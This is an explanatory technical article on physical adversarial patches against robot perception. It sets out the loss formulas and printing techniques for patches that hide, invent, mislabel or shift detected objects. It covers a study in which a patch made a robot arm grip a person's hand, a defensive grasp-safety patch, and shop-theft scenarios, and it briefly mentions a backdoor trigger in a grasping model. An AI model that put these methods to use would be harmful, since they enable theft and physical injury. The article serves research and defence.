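# Physical adversarial patches against robot perception: how printed patterns cause misclassified objects and missed obstacles

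## How a camera-guided robot finds objects and how a patch interferes

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern with colours computed to make a computer-vision model make mistakes when the pattern is in view. An attacker can print it and stick it to a box or a wall without altering the camera or software. A person sees a square of odd colours. The model may miss an object that is there, report one that is not, or mislabel an object.

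These mistakes have physical effects when a machine acts on them. Warehouse robots now choose many of their movements from camera images, and there are so many images that nobody looks at each one. Robin, a fleet of robot arms in Amazon's warehouses, handled up to 5 million packages a day during the evaluation in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023), also from Amazon Robotics, reports up to 6 million.

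Patches grew out of research on adversarial examples, described since 2013, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a neural network give a wrong answer. In most of that work the attacker altered every pixel of a stored image, which nobody can do to a physical scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead covered a small part of the scene with a visible pattern. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and an image classifier reported "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table, the classifier reported "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had computed the sticker over many different images, so it did not depend on the banana, the table or the camera angle.

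A classifier of this kind returns one label for a whole photograph. A picking robot also needs the position of each object, and its software processes the image in more stages.

### One pick from image to placement

Robin lifts single packages out of a pile on a conveyor belt and sets them on small mobile robots. A camera pointing straight down from above the workcell takes a colour image, and the system also records depth. A neural network then outlines each package and labels its material. The software uses these outlines to generate candidate picks, each with a point in space, an orientation for the tool and a set of suction cups to switch on.

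Computing a collision-free movement is slow, so the system usually doesn't have time to check every candidate pick. Robin ranks them first. A model that Li and colleagues trained on about 395,000 earlier picks estimates each candidate's chance of success from features such as the height of the package, the flatness of its surface and the number of active suction cups. The software goes down the ranking, tests whether the arm can reach each point without a collision, and makes the first pick that passes. The robot then scans the package and places it on a mobile robot, which carries it to its drop point.

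Amazon's engineers sort the failures into three kinds: the software finds no feasible pick, the arm drops the package, or the arm lifts more than one package at once. All three categories apply only when the outlines are roughly right. A package without an outline gets no candidate picks, and no later stage can recover it. Robin treats a scene as cleared when no viable pick remains, so a package that the network missed would continue along the belt. The scan after the pick could catch a wrong item, but it cannot detect an item that the arm never lifted.

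Robin illustrates the sequence, but the relevant patch experiments used other equipment. The experiment closest to a working pick is in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022), which used a card-picking arm assembled from an industrial robot, a camera on the gripper and an object detector. An object detector returns a box around each object, with a class and a confidence score, whereas Robin's network returns outlines. The arm's detector belonged to the YOLO ("you only look once") family, as did the main model attacked in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which ran its tests on a shelf with a camera.

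A YOLO detector divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts several boxes. Each box has a position, a size, an object score and class scores. The object score estimates the probability that the box contains any object. Each class score estimates the probability that the object, if there is one, belongs to a given class, such as "orange" or "card". The product of the object score and a class score estimates the probability that the box contains an object of that class, and later software uses this product as the confidence.

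The raw output contains far more boxes than there are objects, so two filters remove the excess. The first discards every box whose score is below a threshold. The second removes duplicates by keeping only the higher-scoring box when two overlap heavily, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Faster R-CNN, a common alternative to YOLO, first proposes regions that may contain something and then classifies them. It also produces an object score and a class score and then removes duplicates, so an attacker can target the same two scores.

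### A toy example

Suppose that a bin holds one bottle of shampoo and that the threshold is 0.5. All the numbers here are invented. The detector predicts a box A around the bottle with an object score of 0.90 and a class score for "shampoo" of 0.95:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

It also predicts a box B, shifted slightly to the left, with scores of 0.80 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.72. Both boxes pass the threshold, but they overlap almost entirely, so the duplicate filter removes B. The grasp planner receives one bottle location, at the centre of A, and the arm picks up the bottle.

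Now someone sticks a patch on the bottle, and the object score of box A falls to 0.40:

0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

Box A fails the threshold, but that alone does not hide the bottle. If box B still scores 0.72, the software keeps it instead of A, and the arm picks the bottle from a slightly different point. To hide the bottle, the patch has to lower the scores of all the boxes that cover it. If it also lowers B's object score to 0.35, the product is 0.315, no box remains, and the software drops the bottle before planning begins. This happens even though the bottle is in plain view and within reach, and the planner, arm and gripper all work.

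The patch only had to lower box A's object score below about 0.53 for the detector to discard the box. An operator could bring the bottle back by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but more false boxes would also pass, and a patch could more easily make the detector report objects that aren't there.

The same two scores and the box position account for four types of attack. The table continues the example.

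| Attack | Change in the detector's output | Toy numbers | Consequence for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | No box remains where there is an object | Object score 0.90 → 0.40; product 0.38 | The arm skips the item, or a mobile robot misses an obstacle |
| Creating | A box appears where there is no object | Object score 0.02 → 0.80; class score 0.90; product 0.72 | The arm grasps at nothing, or a mobile robot stops needlessly |
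| Altering | The box stays and its class changes | "Shampoo" 0.95 → 0.04; "glass jar" 0.02 → 0.85; product with object score 0.90 is 0.765 | The item goes to the wrong bin, or the gripper applies the wrong force |
| Location | The class stays and the position changes | Product still 0.855; centre 12 cm to the left | The gripper closes in the wrong place |

The severity of each error depends on how the software uses the output. A skipped parcel causes a delay or has to be picked by hand, whereas a missed obstacle can cause a collision. A wrong class doesn't matter if the arm treats all objects alike, but the arm in Jia and colleagues' system was designed to put each object in a place that depends on its class. In a shop without staff, a wrong class changes the price charged for the item.

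The attacks also differ in difficulty. A hiding attack only has to lower the scores. An altering attack has to lower the score of the true class, raise the score of another class from near zero, and leave the object score unchanged so that the detector keeps the box. A location attack has to lower the score at the true position and raise the score at a different position for the same class.

An error may also have to last for some time before a robot acts on it. The card-picking arm ignored detections with low confidence and closed its gripper only when the card's coordinates had stayed the same for two seconds. A patch that produced a false position in one video frame and lost it in the next would have made the arm move about without gripping. Jia and colleagues therefore aimed for one fixed false position.

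Some newer robots map images directly to movements without a separate detector. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that printed patches disrupted such robots too.

### How an attacker computes the colours

The attacker looks for the patch colours that make the desired mistake as likely as possible on average. As a formula:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\,L\big(f(A(p,x,t))\big)\Big]$$

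Here *p* is the colours of the patch and *x* is an image of a scene, drawn from a collection. The transformation *t* sets the patch's angle, size, position and brightness. *A(p, x, t)* is the image that results when the transformed patch replaces part of the scene, and *f* is the vision model. The loss *L* gets smaller as the model's output comes closer to the mistake the attacker wants, and 𝔼 is the average over scenes and transformations. Brown and colleagues instead wrote the problem as maximizing the logarithm of the probability of "toaster", which is equivalent to minimizing its negative.

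The choice of loss determines which of the four attacks the general formula produces. For a hiding attack, Na and colleagues used the highest product of object score and class score among the boxes in the area of the patch. In the toy example, this loss is 0.855 before the attack and 0.38 after it. Using the highest product solves the problem of box B because the loss stays high as long as any box's product does. For a creating attack, they used one minus the highest product for the class they wanted to appear. Their loss for an altering attack uses only class scores and penalises both a high score for any other class and a low score for the target. Jia and colleagues added up all the scores above the thresholds, which they considered more effective for moving a position than using only the highest score.

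Small differences in the loss used to compute a patch can change the kind of mistake the detector makes. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed patches that a person holds in front of the body to escape a person detector. When they lowered only the score for the class "person", the detector tended to report some other class in the same spot. When they lowered the product of the class score and the object score, one patch looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering only the object score avoided this problem and hid people more often.

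The attacker finds the best colours for the patch with the same calculation that trains a neural network. In training, software works out how a slight change to each weight would change the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The calculation runs backwards through the network's layers and can continue past the first layer to the pixels of the image. Thys and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed only the patch's pixels.

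This works if every operation between the patch and the loss has a usable slope. The layers of the network do, because training depends on it. Pasting the patch into the image does too. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write the pasted image in a form equivalent to

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where the mask *m* is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the patch the image pixel equals the patch pixel, so the slope passes through unchanged. Outside the patch the slope is zero, and the scene stays as it is. Rotating, scaling and brightening the patch also leave a slope to follow.

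The threshold and the duplicate filter make yes-or-no decisions, and a slight change in one pixel usually alters neither. Attackers therefore work on the scores that enter these filters. Jia and colleagues also needed to restrict the loss to the part of the image that the detector currently identified as the card, so they replaced the hard cut-off with a function that is zero below the threshold and rises linearly above it. The calculation then ignores weak scores but still has a slope where scores are strong.

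The average over *t* is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* because adversarial images that worked on a screen often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. Some researchers had concluded from this that real systems might be safe. At each step, the program draws new random angles, sizes and lighting conditions, applies them, and improves the pattern for the whole batch.

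Researchers tested an attack on 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier returned the attacker's chosen class for 96.4% of the transformed versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally has to change an object more to work under a wider range of transformations. A patch can already use any colour, so making it more robust largely means making it bigger. Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that worked in any image, at any position and on an unfamiliar model, and it had to be considerably larger than the patches other researchers had needed to fool a known model on one fixed image. The average also covers only the conditions the attacker thought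 to include. A camera on a robot's moving wrist passes through many viewpoints during one pick, and *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes flat patches as much less effective in that setting.

### Why a small area can sway the whole output

A patch can mislead a model partly because the attacker controls so many values. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000, three for each pixel. Each value may have only a tiny influence on a score, but the attacker's calculation sets them all to push the score in the same direction, so the influences add up. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simple classifier whose probability for a class rises from 12% to 82% after a small shift in every input value. Researchers have not agreed on a cause, and the survey also gives a different explanation, that training data contain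 too few of the features a model would need to draw the boundaries between classes well.

A patch can change the score of the object beneath it and also the scores of objects elsewhere in the image. Most of these detectors use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer below, so a value deep in the network depends on a wide area of the image. The score for a bottle therefore depends partly on the pixels beside it, which may include a patch. In ordinary scenes this is useful, because surroundings help to identify an object.

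Lee and Kolter's *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch, computed against a YOLO detector, that suppressed almost all the detections in the image, including those of objects far from the patch. Brown and colleagues had expected a detector to report a toaster where their toaster sticker was, but to detect the other objects as usual, because a detector labels each object separately. They attributed the sticker's effect on classifiers to salience. A classifier has to give one label to a photograph that may show several things, so it learns to pick the most conspicuous one, and the sticker is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

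The two results are compatible because they concern patches made for different purposes. Sharma and colleagues report that patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors, because a detector examines many regions and one conspicuous spot does not determine the result for all of them. Brown and colleagues were therefore probably right about classifier patches used unchanged against a detector. An attacker can do much more by computing the patch against the detector itself. The survey adds that the effect weakens as the patch gets farther from the object, and that a larger patch partly compensates.

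### What printing demands of the pattern

A computed patch is a grid of exact colour values, and printing alters them. Printers cannot produce every colour a screen can show, and ink spreads on paper. At a distance, the camera also blends neighbouring dots into one pixel. A pattern of fine speckle may therefore work in a simulation but look evenly grey to a real camera.

Thys and colleagues dealt with this by adding two terms to the loss:

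$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \alpha\,L_{\text{print}} + \beta\,L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The printability term is the sum of the differences between each pixel of the patch and the nearest colour in a list that a common printer can produce. The smoothness term is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so speckle raises it and broad areas of gradually changing colour keep it low. Such areas survive blurring because it blends pixels that are already similar. The factors α and β set how much attacking strength the attacker gives up for a pattern that prints well. Na and colleagues used the same two kinds of term.

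Other researchers measured or simulated the colour errors. Jia and colleagues printed their patches, scanned them, compared the scans with the originals and corrected the colours before the final print. Athalye and colleagues had found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, and they included random colour errors among the transformations. Brown and colleagues did neither. Their sticker had some effect on a phone app for image recognition, but only when it filled a large part of the picture, and they suggested that this might be because they had not corrected for printing. Even with these measures, a patch may lose some of its effect when it is printed and placed in a scene.

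### What the attacker knows and can touch

The attacker needs the model's weights to follow the slope back to the patch. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and can at best observe the model's output for a given image. The attacker can compute the patch against a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim model. The attacker can also query the victim model many times, train a substitute on its outputs, and compute the patch against the substitute. Guesmi and colleagues classify transfer attacks as "grey-box", while Brown and colleagues describe their own test of transfer as black-box.

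Patches often work less well against models other than the one they were computed against. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. In digital tests on images of snacks, Na and colleagues hid about 91% of the products from a YOLO detector with patches computed against that detector, but about 50% with patches computed against Faster R-CNN. This difference matters for estimating risk because keeping a model private limits an attacker to the lower rate unless they can build a good substitute. However, many systems start from public models, and Brown and colleagues computed patches against several models at once to make them work on one they had left out.

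An attacker may have more than knowledge of the model. Jia and colleagues assumed an insider who can read the detector's structure and weights, knows how the software turns coordinates into commands, and can stick something on the card, but cannot change any program. Knowing the two-second rule and the confidence threshold helped them design a patch that passes both. Na and colleagues considered attackers with and without access to the model's scores, and assumed that all attackers know the colour and shape of the products, as any customer does.

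Patches also differ in the physical access they require. Most go on the object itself, which in a warehouse is also the easiest surface for an outsider to reach, because the sender of a parcel decides what is on the wrapping and needs no access to the building. Lee and Kolter's patch can lie anywhere in the camera's view, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the objects it hides. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) put a see-through sticker on the camera lens, which requires only a moment alone with the camera. The sticker kept a detector from finding 42.27% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects.

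### Why a test needs a control patch

A detector may miss a bottle with an adversarial patch across its label because of the patch's computed pattern or because the patch hides the label. Testing a control patch of the same size in the same position, but with random colours or a plain surface, separates these causes. Only the difference between the results with the two patches counts as an effect of the pattern.

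In their person-detection tests, Thys and colleagues took the detector's results on clean images as 100%. The detector still found 87.14% of the people when they had a patch of random noise, but only 26.46% with the best adversarial patch. Covering part of the body therefore reduced detection by about 13 percentage points, and the adversarial pattern reduced it by a further 61. With the patch that lowered only the class score, the detector found 77.58% of the people, not far below the result for random noise.

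Tests by Na and colleagues show how a result without a control could mislead. On digital images of snacks, random noise hid about 34% of the products from YOLO, while adversarial patches hid 91%. Random noise hid about 66% from Faster R-CNN, and adversarial patches hid between 74% and 82%, so most of the effect on Faster R-CNN came from covering the product. The control also matters for transfer, because the borrowed patches hid 50% of the products from YOLO, about 16 percentage points more than random noise did.

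Experiments on robots need a control patch as much as experiments on detectors do. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that even random patches raised the failure rate of simulated robots that act directly on images. Brown and colleagues used a different control, an ordinary picture of a toaster, to test whether any toaster image would fool the classifier. The picture fooled it far less often than the computed patch did.

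A control result from one setting may not carry over to another. When Na and colleagues used random noise as a control in digital images, YOLO missed about a third of the snacks. They then placed a patch of random noise on one snack and one fruit on a real shelf and recorded 150 video frames of each. YOLO failed to classify the snack correctly in only four frames and the fruit in two.

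## A robotic arm that gripped the wrong place

In the card-picking experiment by Jia and colleagues, a person holds out a card and a robot arm takes it. A sticker on the card changes the position the detector reports, so the gripper closes in the wrong place, sometimes on the person's hand. The researchers say they were the first to test a physical attack on an object detector in a complete system, where the error must pass through several programs before anything moves.

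The arm is a UR10e, an industrial model built to work beside people. An industrial company developed the card detector as a case study and presented it at a trade conference in 2019. A person starts the cycle by waving at a camera near the arm's base. A second camera is mounted on the gripper. One computer runs the detector, YOLOv3, on video from this second camera and sends the position of the card's centre to another computer, which compares it with earlier positions. The arm follows the card until the card's position has stayed the same for two seconds. The arm then stops and the gripper closes. The detector stops running at that point, so no later image can correct a wrong position.

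The UR10e has 14 built-in safety functions, including an emergency stop and limits on speed and force. They protect people from severe harm, so the researchers could run the trials with a real hand holding the card. But they don't stop the gripper from closing on a hand, because the arm is carrying out an ordinary command that contains the wrong position.

### Why a position is harder to attack than a class

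With an image classifier, an attacker can measure how far the class probabilities are from the desired ones. The position a detector reports is harder to control, because it comes from whichever box passes the threshold and the duplicate filter, and the attacker has to make the software switch to a different box. Changing the class scores alone can produce a false "card", but the attacker doesn't control where it appears.

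Jia and colleagues computed untargeted patches, which only have to make the reported position wrong, and targeted patches, which have to make the detector report the card at the person's hand.

Their detector knows a single class, "card". A hand therefore shows up in its output as a region with a high object score and a low class score, meaning that something is there but it is probably not a card. The loss for the targeted patch adds up the scores in the card's region and the inverse of the scores in the hand's region:

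$$L = S_{\text{card}} + \frac{1}{S_{\text{hand}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the card's scores total 1.8 and the hand's total 0.5. The loss is 1.8 + 1/0.5 = 3.8. If the patch lowers the card's total to 0.4 and raises the hand's to 1.6, the loss falls to 0.4 + 1/1.6, or about 1.0.

Suppressing the card can conflict with moving the detection to the hand. When the researchers used both object scores and class scores for both regions, the patch suppressed the card most strongly, but the detection didn't always move to the hand. Lowering only the card's object score and raising only the hand's class score moved it there more reliably. A low loss did not guarantee the right position, because the result also depended on where the patch lay in the image. The researchers suspected that the duplicate filter was responsible, and noted that the detector might also report the patch itself as a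 small card. In some images the detector found no object at the hand, perhaps because the lighting or background resembled the hand, and the patch could not raise the hand's score.

### How the stillness rule helps and hurts the attacker

The researchers built the arm's confidence threshold into the loss and aimed for one fixed false position to satisfy the two-second rule. Under that rule, a patch that works on most photographs can still fail on video. As a rough illustration, suppose the detector sends ten positions a second, so the gripper needs 20 matching positions in a row. If a patch produces the chosen false position in 95% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance of 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% it is about 82%. Neighbouring frames in real video are similar, so errors come in runs and the true figures would differ.

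The same rule helps an attacker who only wants to stop the arm from working. If the position jumps in one frame out of ten, the chance that a given run of 20 frames is steady is about 12%, and the card usually stays in the person's hand. Jia and colleagues found that, with a patch in view, the gripper sometimes could not take the card even when the detector had drawn the box correctly. They suggest that the patch made the predictions unstable and that a delay between the camera and the gripper made this worse, so the coordinates never settled long enough to produce a command. An operator who looked only at single frames could have seen correct boxes and concluded that the detector was working.

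### What happened on images and on the arm

The researchers computed the patches on 50 photographs of different cards, held by different people at different angles and distances, and tested them on 30 others. They estimated that an attacker could get enough material from a ten-second video. They then ran 40 trials on the arm, using printed patches.

| Test | Patch | Achieved its aim | Position or grip was wrong |
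|---|---|---|---|
| Digital images | Untargeted | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 |
| Digital images | Targeted at the hand | 7 of 30 (23.33%) | 30 of 30 |
| Robot arm | Untargeted | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 |
| Robot arm | Targeted at the hand | 5 of 20 (25%) | 20 of 20 |

The untargeted patch had a perfect digital score, but the researchers counted any movement of the reported centre as a success. The smallest movement was half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide, which would make no difference to a gripper. The average was 445 pixels, but this includes cases where the patch hid the card from the detector instead of shifting its reported position. When the detector found no card, the software returned the corner of the image as the position, which usually counted as a movement of more than 1,000 pixels.

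The arm results are more informative because the gripper either took the card or did not. The targeted patch made the gripper close on the hand in 5 of 20 trials. In the other 15 it closed somewhere else, so it never took the card.

Jia and colleagues also report a combined success rate of 57.5% (23 of 40), which adds the untargeted patch's 18 successes to the targeted patch's 5, but the two numbers count different outcomes. The paper defines success on the arm as hitting the hand, and an untargeted patch doesn't aim at the hand. The combined "fooling rate" of 95% (38 of 40) works out only if the 18 untargeted successes were trials in which the arm missed the card. So 57.5% is neither the chance of a gripped hand nor the chance of a missed card. The relevant result for the person's safety is 5 of 20 with the targeted patch, and for the reliability of the pick it is 38 of 40 across both patches.

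Twenty trials also leave a wide margin of error. A standard 95% confidence interval for 5 successes ranges from about 9% to 49%. The targeted patch succeeded about as often on the arm (25%) as on digital images (23%), but 20 trials are too few to establish that printing didn't make it less effective.

A more serious gap is that the researchers report no trials with a control patch. They also don't report how many picks succeeded with a clean card, only a frame in which the detector found one with 99.23% confidence. Any sticker covers part of the card, which may have caused some of the untargeted failures. Covering is less likely to explain the five grips on the hand, because there is no obvious reason that hiding part of a card would make the detector report one where the fingers are. Without a control, though, we can't tell how often that would have happened by chance.

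The attack also relied on favourable conditions. The attacker had an insider's access to the system and the card, and training images with backgrounds similar to the real one. The detector reported only one class, whereas a product detector has to tell many apart. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and the result may not hold for newer detectors. The patch was conspicuous, so a person holding the card would probably notice it. The researchers add that a filter that recognises hands might block the attack. The experiment shows that a printed pattern can make a real arm close on a person's hand, but it gives little idea of how often an outsider could do this in a warehouse.

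### Networks that score grasps instead of objects

Many picking systems have no object detector to attack because they score possible grasps without identifying the object. Mahler and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, trained a network to do this on 6.7 million point clouds (sets of measured points on objects' surfaces) made from 1,500 three-dimensional models. Their planner proposes grasps in which two jaws press on opposite sides of an object. The network estimates from a depth image how well each grasp would hold, and the planner ranks the grasps accordingly.

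Other networks skip the proposals and return a quality score, a gripper angle and a gripper width for every pixel. In training, the middle third of each labeled grasp has a quality of 1 and everything else 0. The arm grasps at the pixel with the highest score.

To interfere with such a network, an attacker has to change the ranking. Suppose a bottle has two good grasps, with scores of 0.90 and 0.85, and a poor one near the cap with a score of 0.30. If a pattern lowers the best score to 0.60, the arm uses the second grasp and probably succeeds. If a pattern raises the poor grasp's score to 0.95, the arm tries that grasp and may drop the bottle. Raising one bad grasp's score can therefore do more damage than lowering one good grasp's score. To stop the pick by lowering scores, the pattern would have to affect every good grasp in view.

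*Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* (Alharthi and Brandão, 2024) adapted methods for attacking image classifiers to lower the scores that networks give to grasps. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the attack. In the digital version, changing the brightness of a single pixel reduced the predicted quality of a grasp. In the physical version, placing a barely visible sphere in the scene did the same.

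The difference between a sphere and a printed patch matters for systems that rely on depth. A depth image records distances, so the colours of a flat sticker should leave it almost unchanged. An attacker who wants to alter it has to add or reshape something solid. A printed pattern can more directly affect a network that scores grasps from colour images, or from colour and depth together.

Wang and colleagues object that changing a grasp's predicted score does not necessarily change whether the grasp succeeds. They show a scene in which a grasp with a high predicted score failed and another with a low score succeeded. A lower score also has no effect on a robot that chooses its grasps without a neural network. They instead changed the shapes of objects so that a given grasp needed more force to lift the object or held it less securely. Their objection is strongest against a patch that lowers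 one score, since the arm may take another grasp that works. It is weaker when the score determines where the arm goes and reaching the wrong place is itself dangerous, such as when a person's hand lies among the objects.

### Patches that steer the gripper away from hands

Networks that score grasps are trained to handle unfamiliar objects, so they can also give a high score to a person's hand. They can also choose an object right beside a hand, where the gripper's opening jaws may strike the fingers. Li, Beuran and Chong (2025), in *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction*, used an adversarial patch to reduce both risks.

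Software adds this patch to the camera image before the image goes to the grasping network, so nobody prints or wears the patch. First, a separate network marks the pixels that show the hand. The software then replaces those pixels with the matching part of a pattern computed in advance to have a very high grasp score, and adjusts the colours slightly to suit the hand's current shape.

An earlier study had observed that when an object with a high score comes within about a centimetre of another object, the other object's score drops, sometimes almost to zero at contact. The method therefore disguises the hand as an excellent thing to grasp, which lowers the scores of the objects around it. The software then sets every score on the hand to zero and picks the highest remaining score, which is usually on an object farther away.

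The loss used to compute the pattern rewards a high and even score across the patch. Leaving out a smoothness term like the one used for printed patches, it is

$$L = -\,\text{mean}(Q_{\text{patch}}) + \alpha\,\text{var}(Q_{\text{patch}}) + \gamma\,\big|\min Q_{\text{patch}} - \max Q_{\text{outside}}\big|$$

where *Q* is the map of quality scores and the factors α and γ set the weight of each term. The first term falls as the average score on the patch rises. The second penalises uneven scores. The third brings the patch's weakest pixel up towards the best score anywhere else in the image, so that the patch can compete with every object in view.

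Li, Beuran and Chong computed patches against six grasping networks. On a dataset of cluttered scenes, at least 90% of the patch scored above 0.5 with each network. On a dataset of single objects, the figure ranged from 27.0% to 99.4%. At most 53.7% of the networks' predicted grasps in clutter counted as correct, so a high score there is only weak evidence that an object can be held.

The researchers next tested where the system chose to grasp. They laid out pairs of objects and brought a hand to within half a centimetre of the higher-scoring one, without touching it. In 100 trials, the original network chose a grasp away from both the hand and the nearby object 13% of the time. Setting the hand's scores to zero raised this only to 15%, because the object beside the hand still scored highest. With the patch, the figure was 88%.

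A simpler remedy is to widen the area of zero scores around the hand. In a second set of 100 trials, the choice was safe 40% of the time with a 10-pixel margin, 58% with a 15-pixel margin whose scores recovered gradually towards its edge, and 89% with the patch. The researchers kept the margins narrow because a wide one rules out objects that the arm could safely pick, so the trials don't show whether a wider margin would protect hands better.

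The protection weakens with distance. In tests with 39 objects and five approaches to each, the patch moved the best grasp away from the nearby object in 93.3% of cases at contact, 81.0% at half a centimetre, 47.6% at one centimetre and 17.4% at two. Whether a hand two centimetres away is safe depends on how far the gripper's jaws open.

The researchers used a real arm to measure how often the gripper would collide with a hand. They kept the hand still, stopped the arm at a safe height and then lowered it slowly.

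| Scene | Method | Collisions with a hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects, 100 grasps per method | Original network | 62% |
| | Hand's scores set to zero | 58% |
| | Patch | 16% |
| 30 objects, more than one hand, 150 grasps per method | Zero scores with a margin | 50.7% |
| | Margin with gradual recovery | 36.7% |
| | Patch | 13.3% |

The patch prevented most of the collisions in a test that deliberately put the hand next to the object the arm was most likely to grasp. But about one grasp in seven still ended in a collision, which is far too many for a safety measure. The method also fails if the first network doesn't find the hand, because there is then nowhere to put the patch. None of these comparisons used a control patch. A random or plain pattern over the hand might also change the scores of nearby objects, so the results don't separate the effect of the computed colours from the effect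 of replacing the hand's pixels.

An attacker might try to use the same effect in reverse, by printing a pattern with a high grasp score on a parcel to attract the gripper and lower the scores of the parcels beside it. The experiment offers little evidence on whether this would work, because its patch only had to exist in software and was made without the random changes that help a pattern survive printing. *Safe AI-Powered Visual Grasping for Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, 2026) describes a different attack, in which a backdoor planted in the model changes the grasp scores when a trigger comes into view. Unlike an adversarial patch, a backdoor requires tampering with the model beforehand.

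The first version of the protective patch worked only on colour images, although many grasping systems also use depth. In *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) added a second patch that replaces the measured distances on the hand. They computed the two patches together, and both cover the same pixels. Because grasping networks tend to respond more strongly to depth than to colour, the method rebalances the two when it fits the patches to the hand. It also allows larger depth changes at greater distances, where the sensor is noisier.

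Xie and colleagues tested three of these refinements separately, each on three networks. Each refinement raised the patch's score on two networks and lowered it on the third, and no change exceeded 3.3 percentage points. They attribute the lower scores to networks originally designed for only colour or only depth.

The researchers then tested the method with a hand that approached the object the arm was reaching for, withdrew, and approached again. An attempt counted as a success if the arm turned away, came back and turned away a second time. The arm did this in 21 of 25 attempts (84%) with the patches as first computed, and in 23 of 25 (92%) with the patches fitted to the hand. A difference of two attempts is too small to show that the fitting helped. The researchers report no attempts without a patch, so the effect of the patches can't be separated from the effect of setting the hand's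 scores to zero and updating the grasp as the hand moved.

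## Products hidden, invented and mislabelled on a shelf

Unlike a network that scores grasps, a robot arm that fills customers' orders has to identify a particular product among others. Na and colleagues tested patches against this kind of recognition, using them to hide, invent and mislabel snacks and fruit under a shop camera. The experiment ended with the boxes that the detector returned, and included no robot, picking or payment.

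The researchers had in mind shops without staff, where cameras record what customers take and software charges them for it. They chose these shops partly because operators are removing other sensors to save money. By their account, Amazon replaced the depth cameras and weight sensors in its cashierless shops with ordinary colour cameras in 2023. Without weight sensors, a shop has no scale readings to reveal the detector's mistakes. A thief could hide an expensive item from the detector or make it register as a cheap one.

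### The shelf, the products and the camera

Na and colleagues trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on 21 classes of snack, then trained both again on 10 classes of fruit. Each product group had between 1,500 and 1,700 training images before the researchers added altered copies. All four trained detectors worked well on clean test images without patches, with a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1) of at least 0.994.

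For the physical tests, the researchers set up a shelf with a webcam and used YOLOv5 as the only detector. The snacks were real, and the fruit were realistic replicas. In each test, a printed patch stayed in view for 150 consecutive video frames, or about five seconds at the camera's full frame rate. They tested hiding with five randomly chosen products from each group. For creating and altering, they also chose five target classes, the products that the detector was supposed to report by mistake.

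| Shelf test with YOLOv5 | Snacks | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 69.1% of frames | 77.6% of frames |
| Creating | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Altering | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Random-noise patch, frames without the correct product | 2.7% (4 of 150) | 1.3% (2 of 150) |

Random-noise patches barely affected detection on the shelf, so the computed pattern caused nearly all of the hiding, and covering part of the product caused very little. The researchers tested noise patches on only one snack and one fruit. Testing more products would have made this comparison stronger, because some products were easier to hide with a patch than others.

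The number of frames also makes the averages look more precise than they are. Successive frames of a motionless shelf are almost identical, so 750 frames of five snacks are closer to five observations than to 750. Different snacks could have given a noticeably different average.

Na and colleagues printed the patches in two sizes and filmed them from the front and the side, in bright and dim light. Their example frames include successful attacks with small patches, at an angle and under different lighting. They don't report separate success rates for these conditions, so the tests don't show how quickly the effect weakens as the patch gets smaller or turns away from the camera.

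### What counts as hidden or invented

The researchers measured hiding as the share of products that the detector failed to identify correctly. By that formula, a bag of crisps that the detector reports as biscuits would count as hidden, even though the detector still draws a bounding box around it. A picking arm would leave a product with no bounding box where it is, but it might pick up the mislabelled crisps for an order of biscuits.

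Lowering the object score worked well against YOLOv5, but lowering the class score worked better against Faster R-CNN. Na and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN's classification stage can still recognise an item after a patch has lowered its object score. Lowering the two scores multiplied together hid the most items in every case they tested. Thys and colleagues got their best results on people by lowering the object score alone, but that choice does not seem best for every detector and object.

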